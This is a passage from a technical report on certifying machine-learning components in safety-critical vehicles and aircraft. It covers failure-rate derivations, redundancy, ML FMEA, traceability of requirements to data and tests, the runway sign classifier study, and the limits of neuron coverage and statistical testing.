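Pr(failure) = Σ *e*(*x*) Pr(*x*)

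Here Pr(*x*) is how often image *x* occurs, and *e*(*x*) is 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The failure probability therefore depends on both the network and its ODD, so the same weights would have a different failure probability at a foggier airport.

The next step is to calculate the time available for detection. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot needs three seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second, and the camera must detect the sign from 85 metres away. Reacting and braking take about 66 metres, which leaves a little over a second for detection, during which the network processes 12 images.

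Pai requires the code to confirm a sign when the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12, so seven misses mean no alert. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai rounds down to a requirement of at most 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. So a network that misses one image in ten can be good enough for a system that may miss only two signs in 10,000.

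The choice of formula can determine whether a design appears to meet the limit. The earlier assessment used a cruder approximation and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections out of 12. Under Pai's formula, that design would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

The weak point is the assumption that misses in different images are independent. Twelve images taken within about a second show nearly the same scene, so if glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Pai concedes this but argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, which testers must then check on realistic image sequences. That defence works only if testers check the per-sign limit directly. For example, a network could miss all 12 images of one sign in 100 because of glare, and 9 per cent of the images of other signs. Its average miss rate would be just under 0.1,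 so it would meet the per-image requirement, but it would miss at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the per-sign limit.

The method also covers only missed detections. It assumes a working camera and no objects that look like "No Entry" signs, and Pai plans to add false detections later. The failure condition is also minor, which is the easiest case. The same steps could in principle be applied to a catastrophic one, but no test could confirm the resulting limit.

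The miss rate can also drift in service as the scenery changes. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to update the risk estimate while the vehicle drives. A monitor compares camera images of traffic signs with the training data and flags any that differ too much. A probabilistic model combines the flag with speed, distance and sensor quality, and can switch a vehicle in a convoy to a simpler fallback mode. The paper tests this only in simulation.

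### Redundancy and shared errors

Requiring radar to confirm what the camera detects can keep a single error from reaching the brakes. Such redundancy can also lower the level of assurance each part needs, which is why *ARP 4754A Introduction*, a guide by the consultancy Patmos Engineering, describes the DAL as a product of both the system architecture and the safety analysis. Under ARP4754, if two independent parts must both fail to cause a catastrophe, a team may develop both to level B, or one to A and the other to C. ISO 26262 similarly lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts at B, or between one at C and one at A. In principle, a conventional DAL A monitor could therefore allow a DAL C network to take part in a critical function.

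All of this depends on the failures being independent. The FAA does not accept a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and it treats a set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. Aircraft engineers therefore carry out a common mode analysis to check that events combined in a fault tree are independent in the finished design, as the training company AFuzion's *ARP4761A Introduction* explains.

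How much a second network helps depends heavily on whether the two fail independently. Suppose each network misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the car brakes if either reports one. If they fail independently, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. Now suppose each network also misses a tenth of the obstacles the other misses. Both then miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000, so adding the second network reduces misses by a factor of ten instead of a thousand.

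*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) is the classic evidence, from ordinary software, that independence is hard to get. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs separately from one specification, then ran them all on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of those inputs, far more than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Some inputs were hard to handle, and people working separately made mistakes on the same ones.

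Two networks have even more ways to fail together. If both are trained on the same images, neither learns from the rare scenes those images leave out. If annotators used the same labelling guide for both, its omissions affect both networks, as with the vehicles on the hard shoulder in the earlier example. Changing the size of one network or starting its training from different random weights removes neither problem. Separate data or a different kind of sensor should help more, although heavy rain can degrade a camera and some other sensors at the same time. A team that wants credit for redundancy should measure how often the two parts fail on the same cases.

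### Looking for failures in the ML pipeline

Error rates measure the finished model but give little indication of which step in developing it could go wrong. Car makers look for such steps with process failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method they developed mainly for factories. A team writes down how each step of a process could fail and why, then scores the result.

In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply the method to building a model. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and Seifert works at the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They divide the work into 11 steps and supply a template that already lists failures and controls. The table gives one example for each step.

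| Step | Possible failure | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | A late request leads to data from the wrong season | Specify season, place, time of day and weather |
| Collect data | The data lacks rare events | Sample varied scenes, including unusual ones |
| Ingest data | Camera and radar timestamps disagree | Synchronise the sensors and cross-check them |
| Validate data | Corrupt records reach training | Check the structure of every record automatically |
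| Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values biases the data | Use a standard cleaning procedure |
| Train model | The model fits the training data too closely | Compare results across different subsets of the data |
| Tune model | Poor settings reduce performance | Search the settings systematically |
| Analyse model | The team relies on one metric | Use several metrics and study the errors |
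| Deploy model | The team cannot undo a bad release | Keep a way back to a known version |
| Validate model | The test data derives from the training data | Collect an independent test set |
| Analyse feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor for drift and set ranges for safety indicators |

For each row, the team scores severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (how likely the failure is to escape notice), usually from 1 to 10. It multiplies the three to get a risk priority number. Schmitt and colleagues leave these scores to the user. Their row on missing values appears below, filled in for the motorway example with invented specifics and scores.

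| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing (guide word: "Missing") |
| Cause | The cleaning script deletes every image without a radar reading; the radar loses most readings in heavy rain |
| Effect on the vehicle | The network has seen little spray and reports it as an obstacle; the car brakes hard |
| Current control | A standard cleaning procedure |
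| Scores | Severity 10 × occurrence 4 × detection 6 = 240 |
| Action | Keep the images, mark the reading as missing, and compare the share of rain images before and after cleaning |
| Owner | Data engineering lead |
| Scores after the action | 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 |

The row is useful because it connects a line in a data-cleaning script to a car braking on a wet motorway. The data engineer who wrote the script may never have seen the hazard analysis, and the safety engineer has probably never read the script.

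Some of the template's controls barely address the failures they are listed against. For inadequate feature engineering (choosing and preparing the inputs a model learns from), it suggests documenting the transformations, which helps people find the mistake later but does not prevent it. It also lists deployment before validation, although a truck maker should validate a release before deploying it. The priority number can rank a nuisance above a fatal failure, for example when the nuisance scores 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 and the fatal failure scores 40. The car industry's main FMEA handbook replaced the number in 2019 with a table that gives severity more weight. Schmitt and colleagues do not show that the method helps on a real project, which they leave to future work. For now, the template is best used as a checklist of things to investigate.

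### What a tool must record

For each hazard, a tool for this work should store the final level and the reasoning behind it: the driving situation or flight phase, each score, who gave the score and why. If a supplier later fits a stronger brake actuator, an engineer can then find the C2 rating that relied on the weaker one.

Each error-rate requirement needs to include the full calculation behind it, with units. The network's limit of one sustained false alarm per 1,000 hours was derived partly from the radar's figure of one in 10,000, so the tool should flag that limit when somebody replaces the radar. Any claim that parts fail independently should link to the measured overlap in their errors and list any data, labels or sensors they share.

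Each FMEA row should link to the hazard that its failure could cause and take its severity from that hazard. Otherwise the data team may give a data-cleaning error a severity of 4 while the safety team has rated the resulting hazard S3.

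## Tracing requirements to data, models and tests

A limit of one sustained false alarm per 1,000 hours protects people only after engineers have built a detector that meets it and tested that it does. With traceability, anyone can follow the limit back to the hazard it came from and forward to the data and model meant to meet it and the tests that check it.

### Following the links in both directions

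DO-178C calls the software requirements high-level, to distinguish them from the low-level requirements in the design. For the fuel-transfer software, one chain of links might look like this (the identifiers and line numbers are invented):

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement S-4 | Keep the wing tanks within 300 kg of each other |
| High-level requirement H-12 | Switch the pump on within one second when the measured difference exceeds 250 kg for five seconds |
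| Low-level requirement L-31 | Start a timer when the difference exceeds 250 kg, and reset it when the difference falls back |
| Code | Timer module, lines 40 to 58 |
| Test T-77 | An imbalance lasting 4.9 seconds, then one lasting 5.1 |

Engineers follow the links downwards to check whether the team has implemented and tested every requirement. If the requirement about invalid gauge readings has no link to a test, probably nobody has tested it.

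They follow the links upwards to find out whether every piece of code serves a requirement. Suppose a programmer added a routine that runs the pump for ten seconds at start-up, to help with bench tests, and forgot to take it out. The software could pass every test written from the requirements, because none of those tests checks for this behaviour. But the routine has no link to a requirement, so somebody has to justify it or remove it.

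Some low-level requirements legitimately have no parent. For example, the designers may decide to read the gauges 20 times a second, although no higher-level requirement specifies a rate. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and the team must pass them to the safety engineers, who check that none creates a new hazard.

At Levels A to C the chain runs down to the code, while at Level D it stops at the high-level requirements. At any level, a link records only that somebody thought two things belonged together. For example, an engineer could link the five-second rule to a test that holds the imbalance for a minute, but that test would miss a timer wrongly set to 50 seconds.

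### Whether trace links help developers

Keeping these links up to date is tedious, and the main experimental evidence that they help comes from the software-engineering researchers Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed. In their larger published experiment, from 2015, 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects. They had trace links for only half the tasks, and they sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With links, they worked 24 per cent faster on average and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions. In an earlier report, from 2012, 52 participants worked 21 per cent faster with links and produced 60 per cent more correct solutions.

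The large gain in correctness matters more for safety. But the participants received the links ready-made, so the experiments measured the benefit of the links and not the work of creating and maintaining them. The participants also used the links to find the code that implements a requirement. A trained network has no identifiable part that implements a given requirement, so an ML team may not gain as much.

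### Where the chain breaks

Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map a trained network's weights to the functions the network performs, and conclude that an ML model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives.

Weights are hard to trace to requirements because there are so many of them and because each one serves all the requirements slightly. The usual image network slides small grids of weights across the whole picture, so a single weight helps to judge every patch of every image, whether it shows a sign or the sky. Training also sets each weight in response to all the images together.

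An engineer can read the code around the weights but learns little from it, because it consists mainly of loops that multiply and add. A programmer could correctly link every line to every requirement, but the links would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish one requirement from another.

Machine learning weakens the upward check most. A network may have learned to recognise one airport's signs partly from the building behind them. Like the forgotten start-up routine, this behaviour traces to no requirement, but engineers cannot find it by looking for code without a requirement.

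According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers can trace a requirement to training data, learning settings and test cases, but not to the part of the network that deals with it. They can therefore show that the network handles particular examples, but not that it meets the requirement in general. The paper suggests linking more tests and simulations to each requirement, or rewriting requirements to say more clearly which cases the component can and cannot detect. Rewriting may give the team a narrower claim that it can support better, but a less useful product.

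*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes a choice between linking requirements to specific parts of the network and linking them to training examples, such as a million images of pedestrians crossing roads. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Aravantinos and Diehl looked for the network's equivalents of code and low-level requirements and proposed several replacement links. They also proposed tracing the trial and error of development. For example, a network may have 50 layers only because a smaller one missed distant signs, in which case the record of that failed attempt is the best available explanation for its size.

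### From requirements to data, and from data to tests

The replacement chain links requirements to data and tests instead of to the model's weights. For example, a requirement that a runway-debris detector find loose bolts on wet runways leads to a data requirement that the training and test sets both contain images of such bolts. Annotators tag these images, and testers report results for each tag as well as for the whole test set.

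Suppose the test set has 1,000 images of debris, 930 on dry runways and 70 on wet ones, and the detector finds the debris in 921 of the dry images and 50 of the wet ones. It finds 97 per cent overall, which may look good enough, but only 71 per cent on wet runways. The tag shows the lower rate, and the link shows which requirement is at risk.

The upward check also works to some extent. If 2,000 images show snow and the ODD excludes snow, those images serve no requirement, and somebody should ask why they are in the training set.

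These links are weaker than the ones they replace, because training images only influence what a network does, whereas code determines what a program does. A link from a requirement to training images shows that the network had the chance to learn the required behavior, and a link to test images shows whether it succeeded on those images.

### The W-shaped process

European guidance builds this chain into a complete development process. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* sets out the W introduced earlier, in which the first V produces a trained model and the second puts it on the aircraft. EASA is basing its current rulemaking on Issue 02 of this document. The main steps and the links they need are:

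| Step | What the team does | What it links |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Writes requirements for the ML constituent, its ODD and its data | ODD conditions to the conditions in which the whole system operates |
| Data management | Collects, labels, cleans and splits the data | Each data set to its original sources, through every processing step |
| Learning management | Chooses the type of model, the training algorithm and the acceptable scores | The error that training reduces to the performance measures that matter for safety |
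| Training | Trains models and compares them on the validation set | Validation scores to the same performance measures |
| Learning verification | Tests the trained model on the test set and against the requirements | Every requirement to a test case |
| Implementation | Converts the model for the aircraft's computer | Each conversion to an assessment of its effect |
| Integration | Tests the converted model on that computer, then with the real sensors | Every requirement to a test case, again |
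| Completeness check | Confirms that the data and tests cover the ODD | Test data to the whole range of ODD conditions |

Traditional methods then take over, and the team verifies the requirements on the complete system.

The first row needs care because the system and the network can have different limits. An aircraft may operate in fog even though its sign-reading network does not. The ODD may also include conditions that matter only to the sensor, such as blur from a vibrating camera. In exceptional cases, the team may train on a wider range than the system will meet to improve the model. EASA wants experts in both the aircraft system and the network to review the conditions and their ranges.

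Decisions about data can also create derived requirements. For example, a data engineer might discard every image in which the sign is less than 20 pixels wide because the labels are unreliable at that size. The network would then never learn from distant signs, which would change how early it can warn the pilot. Under EASA's guidance, the team must send such decisions to the safety engineers, as it would the gauge-reading rate.

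If the trained model does badly on the test set, the team may go back to add data or change the training, then test again. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set and force the team to create a new one, in which case every link to the old set needs review.

Between the two Vs, engineers write a description of the trained model that leaves out everything needed only for training. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, treat this description as the bridge between the model the data scientists tested and the one the aircraft runs. Most of them work at Airbus Helicopters. If *f* is the correct answer, *f*₁ the trained model and *f*₂ the installed one, then for every test input

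|*f*₂ − *f*| ≤ |*f*₁ − *f*| + |*f*₂ − *f*₁|

Suppose a network that estimates the distance to a sign may be wrong by at most 0.50 metres, and the trained model's worst error on the test set is 0.42 metres (these figures are also invented). The installed model will stay within the limit on the test images if its estimates differ from the trained model's by no more than 0.08 metres. With enough effort, engineers can make the two models give identical outputs, so the link from the trained model to the installed one can be exact, unlike the link from the requirements to the trained model.

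EASA's W-shaped process adds many trace links around the model but does not require any into the model itself, so the original gap in traceability remains. When Dmitriev and colleagues later compared DO-178C with the 2023 version of EASA's guidance, they found no equivalent of the objective that low-level requirements trace to high-level ones.

### A runway sign classifier, first at Level D

The most detailed public attempt to apply this approach is a series of studies from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, which culminates in Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*. The system uses a forward-facing camera and a neural network to find and read airport signs while the aircraft taxis. The researchers describe three possible versions:

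- An information display for pilots, who keep watching for signs themselves. A failure would have a minor effect, so the system gets DAL D.
- A safety monitor that warns the crew or brakes automatically, for example when the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without clearance. It gets DAL C.
- A part of a fully autonomous taxiing system, at DAL B or A depending on the type of aircraft.

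They built the first version in 2022 using their scheme for Level D, in which the finished network replaces the low-level software requirements. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, so nobody has to trace the network's untraceable weights. The written requirements the team uses to train the network count as both system requirements and high-level software requirements, so those two levels are linked automatically.

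This is a fair reading of the rules, and the scheme still calls for testing against every high-level requirement. But it does not make the weights readable. The Level D result shows that the standard requires little below the high-level requirements when a failure would be minor.

### The same classifier at Level C

The low-level objectives apply at Level C, so the researchers worked around them by adding a second network and a monitor that compares the two networks' outputs. If both networks detect the same type of sign in nearly the same place, the monitor passes on the first network's output. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. The researchers argue that each network then needs only DAL D, although the whole system is DAL C.

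That argument requires the networks to fail independently, so the team wrote requirements for keeping them apart:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which proposes locations and then classifies them |
| Size of the image-processing core | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

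Different people developed the two networks, and the team kept the datasets in separate repositories so that images could not leak from one to the other. The requirements also called for different electronic hardware, but the team tested the models without running them on aircraft computers.

To compare positions, the monitor divides the area the two predicted boxes share by the total area they cover together. The result is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The team set the minimum at 0.32 so that the system would give a valid output more than 95 per cent of the time. Two boxes of equal size reach this value when they share just under half their area.

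The threshold therefore comes from a target for availability. The study reports how closely the networks agree, but not how often both are wrong in the same way, which the safety argument depends on. It also gives a standard deviation of 0.54 for the overlap, which is an error because a value between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The researchers' fitted curve implies about 0.15.

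The team examined 23 objectives that Level C adds to Level D. It met 14 directly. Another four concern tests of the finished program, and the team covered them by testing the models. The remaining five include code coverage and tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones. The team justified these five by pointing to the two networks and the monitor. At Level C, it therefore left the gap in tracing and argued that the architecture makes it acceptable.

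The work is a research case, not a certification. The researchers judged compliance themselves, left the camera and its image processing out of the study, and used only simulated images. The second network reached an average precision of 100 per cent on its test set, which is encouraging but provides little evidence of how it would handle a scratched sign at a real airport.

### What DataTrace found

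For traceability, the most useful part of the study is its treatment of data. The team turned the system's operating conditions into written data requirements. The datasets had to contain images with each of these values:

| Condition | Required values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego | 3 |
| Weather | Fair, rain, snow, fog | 4 |
| Time of day | Dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk | 4 |
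| Distance to the sign | 10–12 m, 12–14 m, 14–16 m | 3 |
| Camera height | 1.0–1.3 m, 1.3–1.6 m, 1.6–1.9 m | 3 |
| Sideways distance from the sign's centre line | 0–0.7 m, 0.7–1.4 m, 1.4–2 m | 3 |

While preparing the data, the team tagged each file with the conditions it showed. It then wrote DataTrace, an extension to an existing traceability tool. DataTrace fetches the requirements from the team's database, links each one to the images with the matching tag, and produces a table and a chart of how many images are linked to each requirement. The researchers used the table to pick samples and check that the images met the requirements.

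The published table covers 552 images, spread unevenly across conditions and cities. It lists 228 images in fair weather and 48 in snow, and 218 from Boston and 48 from San Diego. The time-of-day counts range from 72 in the afternoon to 180 at dawn and add up to 552. The four weather counts add up to only 480, so 72 images apparently have no weather tag, which the paper doesn't explain. Distance and camera height each have a single row covering all 552 images, so the table doesn't show how many images fall into each range.

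These gaps don't discredit a research project, and they are visible only because the team published the counts. An ML team without tags would not know it had few images of snow.

Tagging was probably also easier than it would be on a real project, because the person who creates an image in a simulator chooses the weather and the distance. With recorded video, somebody has to decide when drizzle becomes rain and measure how far away the sign was.

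Tracing will not reveal whether the requirements themselves are incomplete. For example, the list of data requirements does not include night images. That is fine if the system never operates at night. If it does, both networks have the same gap, despite their separate simulators and programmers, because both datasets follow the same list.

### Twenty values and 1,296 combinations

The six conditions have 3 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 20 values between them, so a complete set of links needs at least one image for each of 20 values. Four images are enough:

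| Image | Airport | Weather | Time | Distance | Height | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | San Francisco | Fair | Morning | 10–12 m | 1.0–1.3 m | 0–0.7 m |
| 2 | Boston | Snow | Dawn | 12–14 m | 1.3–1.6 m | 0.7–1.4 m |
| 3 | San Diego | Fog | Afternoon | 14–16 m | 1.6–1.9 m | 1.4–2 m |
| 4 | Boston | Rain | Dusk | 10–12 m | 1.0–1.3 m | 0–0.7 m |

A traceability report on these four images would show every requirement linked and no gaps. Nobody would trust a network tested on them.

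The aircraft encounters the conditions in combination, and there are 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations. Even if each of the study's 552 images showed a different combination, 744 combinations, more than half, would have no image. Snow appears in 324 combinations, and the 48 snow images can cover at most 48 of them.

One method EASA suggests for checking whether a dataset is complete is to divide the range of conditions into cells, one for each combination, and count the images in each. The number of cells grows quickly, though. Adding two more conditions with four values each would turn 1,296 cells into 20,736.

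EASA also expects the team to evaluate performance with "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". If this means every pair of values, such as fog with dusk or snow with the longest distance, the sign classifier has 166 pairs. Each image covers 15 of them, so a few hundred well-chosen images could cover them all several times. The published counts are for single conditions, so they cannot show which pairs the study covered. Testing every pair could also miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun on a wet sign seen from the side.

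Some empty cells do not matter. It hardly ever snows in San Diego, so a team could reasonably exclude that combination if it records the decision. EASA's guidance allows this because it lets the permitted range of one condition depend on the value of another. For the remaining empty cells, the team needs either images or an argument that the network will behave there as it does in neighbouring cells.

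### Traceability and lineage

ML teams that use an experiment tracker often say they already have traceability. What they usually have is lineage, the record of what went into a model. The two records answer different questions:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Which requirement asks for images of signs in snow, and which images meet it? | Traceability |
| Which of those images did training run 412 use? | Lineage |
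| Which version of the cleaning script processed them? | Lineage |
| Which test result shows that the network reads signs in snow? | Traceability |
| Does that result belong to the model now on the aircraft? | Both |

Some sources add to the confusion by using "traceability" to mean lineage. EASA's guidance uses "data traceability" for the path from a dataset back to its sources, including every intermediate step. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) also uses the word for lineage, although the lineage it describes is unusually detailed.

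Chen and colleagues complain that trackers such as MLflow record datasets and model versions, but not what happened to individual examples. Their system, FG-Trac, logs whether each example went into the training, validation or test set, when the training code used it, and which model version resulted. It then computes a digital fingerprint of the logs and stores it on a blockchain, so an auditor can detect later changes to the logs.

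FG-Trac also estimates how much each training example affected a given prediction. At several saved points during training, it calculates in which direction each example pushes the weights. With *w*ₖ for the weights at saved point *k* and *L* for the error, the influence of training example *j* on example *i* is

Σₖ ∇*L*(*i*; *w*ₖ) · ∇*L*(*j*; *w*ₖ)

The score is positive if reducing the error on one example also tends to reduce the error on the other, and negative if it tends to increase it. In a test on 60,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, a picture of a deer had scores between about 9 and 12 for its strongest effects on other deer pictures, and around −1.6 for pictures of frogs, cats and horses.

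On that dataset, the logging hardly slowed training. An average pass through the data took 9.47 seconds with logging and 9.31 without. Accuracy was 76.2 per cent with logging and 76.4 without, and the logs took up about 1.2 gigabytes after 100 passes. On two sets of brain scans with a more complex network, each pass took about 2.5 and 2.9 times as long with logging as without. All these datasets are far smaller than a car maker's video archive, and the resources needed to compute the influence scores grow with the number of examples multiplied by the number of weights.

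FG-Trac doesn't record which requirement an example serves, but a team could, in principle, combine it with tags like those in DataTrace. If the sign classifier misread a sign in snow, engineers could then check whether the training images that most influenced the answer showed snow or fair weather. That would give them a clue about which data requirement to strengthen, but it wouldn't show which weights handle snow. Chen and colleagues have not tested this use. They assume that the people running the training leave logging on, because the fingerprint protects only what has been logged.

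## Testing a learned component well enough

Trace links can show that every requirement for a runway-debris detector has a test, but not whether the tests are enough. Engineers who write ordinary airborne software partly answer that question by measuring how much of the code their tests run. That measurement is almost useless for a neural network, so ML teams have to combine other kinds of evidence, each of which covers only some of the ways a network can fail.

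### Structural coverage in ordinary code

Testers write test cases from the requirements and run them while a tool records which parts of the code execute. Engineers call the result structural coverage, and DO-178C uses three grades of it. For example, one line of the fuel software switches the transfer pump on if three conditions are all true: the imbalance has lasted five seconds, the left gauge reading is valid, and the right gauge reading is valid.

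| Grade | Lowest level that requires it | What the tests must do | Fewest tests for this line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | C | Run every statement | 1 |
| Decision coverage | B | Make every decision come out both true and false | 2 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | A | Also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | 4 |

Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" between the two gauge checks. A test with all three conditions true correctly starts the pump, and a test with no lasting imbalance correctly leaves it off. These two tests achieve full statement and decision coverage but miss the mistake. MC/DC also requires a test with one valid gauge and one invalid gauge, and in that test the pump starts when it should not.

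Code that no test runs can also indicate unintended functions or shortcomings in the requirements or tests, as Dmitriev and colleagues point out. For example, a programmer may have left in a branch that runs the pump whenever a maintenance switch is on. Tests written from the requirements never set the switch, so the coverage tool marks the branch as unexecuted and somebody has to explain it. But this method would miss the forgotten routine that ran the pump at every start-up, because every test would execute it.

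### Why the measure fails for networks

A network's code is mostly loops, and any image passes through all of them, so full code coverage does not show whether the network mistakes bridge shadows for lorries. *DeepXplore* (2017) tested several networks and found that ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code but activated fewer than 34 per cent of the neurons. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which a single random input achieved full coverage. They conclude that a team can meet DO-178C's coverage objectives for a network, but that the result is not representative and the team must look for unintended functions in some other way.

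*DeepXplore* proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons covered. Researchers have since produced many variants, which *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) catalogues. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count the sections reached. Others are based on groups of neurons.

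The results for coverage have been discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried a measure modelled on MC/DC with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images (correlation −0.54), meaning images altered slightly to make the network err. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several measures with the number of faults found and judged coverage a poor indicator of that number.

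Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a weak correlation with adversarial images does not by itself show that a coverage measure is bad. A test set made up entirely of strange cases can find many faults and still cover little, in ordinary software as much as in networks. But they found more basic defects in NLC, a leading measure from 2023 that adds up how much neurons' outputs vary and vary together. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests that give +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, so extra testing can lower the score. NLC's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when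 to stop testing.

The newest study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested coverage measures on language models. It found that inputs which made the models err added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with random noise. The measures were better at recognising varied test sets, and behaved as they should in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of diversity and 30 of 33 for another. They helped slightly when used to guide the generation of new adversarial tests, by 4.56 per cent according to the abstract and 3.35 per cent according to the introduction. Neuron coverage may therefore help a team notice that its test images are all alike. It is not a replacement for structural coverage, because nobody has shown that a high score means few remaining faults.

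### Counting failures instead

A team can also treat the network as a sealed box, test it on a random sample of the situations it will meet, and estimate how often it fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent.

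To support a failure limit of 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. A network whose failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass that test only 5 per cent of the time, so a network has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing.

The motorway example allowed one false braking per 10 million hours. Supporting that rate directly takes about 30 million hours of driving without a false braking. 100 test cars driving day and night would need 34 years to cover those hours. If a car brakes falsely once during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

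The engineers in that example divided the limit between the network and the radar, but this reduces testing time less than it seems to. The network was allowed one sustained false alarm per 1,000 hours, which takes 3,000 hours without one to support. The radar could confirm at most one in 10,000 of those false alarms, which takes 30,000 false alarms to test. At one per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take 30 million hours. The team could instead quickly check the radar at 30,000 ordinary moments, but would then have to argue that the radar is no more likely to err when the network does, and a steel bridge over the road might cause both to err.

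### What the test data must be like

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the trials are independent and representative.

Suppose a sign detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 test images, but the images show only 250 signs, each photographed 12 times as the aircraft rolls past. The images are closer to 250 independent trials than to 3,000, so the upper limit the test supports for the error rate is 3/250, or 1.2 per cent, instead of 0.1 per cent. Teams should therefore count encounters with signs instead of images. They must also avoid using the test set during development.

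Trials are representative if they include each condition in the same proportion as in service. If a tenth of a car's driving is in rain but the testers recorded only dry roads, a network that fails every time it rains could still complete 3,000 trials without a failure. Its true failure rate would be at least 10 per cent, a hundred times the limit.

Representativeness is hard to measure. EASA commissioned a two-year project on methods for approving ML, with EU Horizon Europe funding. *MLEAP*, the project's 2024 final report by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data is complete and representative. The team tried academic methods and commercial tools on tables, images and speech. No tool isolated even a subset of the factors, and the results were "fuzzy" enough to need careful interpretation by experts. So although the arithmetic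 of 3/*n* is exact, its assumption that the test data is representative depends on judgement.

### Tests by condition and robustness tests

Teams also report results separately for each condition, because an overall rate can hide a weakness like the debris detector's on wet runways. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports results this way for a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. The network's overall scores met the requirements, but its performance fell when the images were noisy or the surroundings changed. Some of the data lacked records of lighting or weather, which limited what the team could test.

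Sridhar and colleagues then combine all their checks into a weighted score out of 100, with 90 or more counting as "optimal assurance". This seems unwise, because good documentation can offset poor performance in fog, which testing by condition is supposed to reveal.

Sample size limits what these tests can show. The runway sign classifier had 1,296 combinations of conditions. To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in every combination, a team would need 3.9 million independent encounters. A rate of 1 in 20 would need about 78,000. A team will usually have to accept a loose limit on the failure rate for each combination and apply a strict limit only to the average.

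Robustness tests start from images the network handles correctly and disturb them with blur, noise or an object that hides part of the view. The original label normally still applies, so the disturbed images rarely need new labels. However, the tests cover only the disturbances that somebody thought of, and artificial noise may not look much like the effect of a dirty lens.

Engineers can sometimes replace such samples with a proof. For a network *f* and an image *x*, they show that

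*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within a distance *ε* of *x*

If *ε* allows each pixel to change by up to 1 per cent, the proof covers every pattern of such changes, far more than anyone could test. But it doesn't cover snow on a sign, which changes many pixels by much more than 1 per cent. It also applies to only one image, so the next sign needs a new proof. Galibert and colleagues found that, except for networks with few inputs, nearly all the robustness properties engineers can currently verify are local in this sense.

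### Generalisation bounds

Learning theorists have tried to limit the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. One of the simplest results applies when the training algorithm picks one model from a finite number *M*. With 95 per cent confidence,

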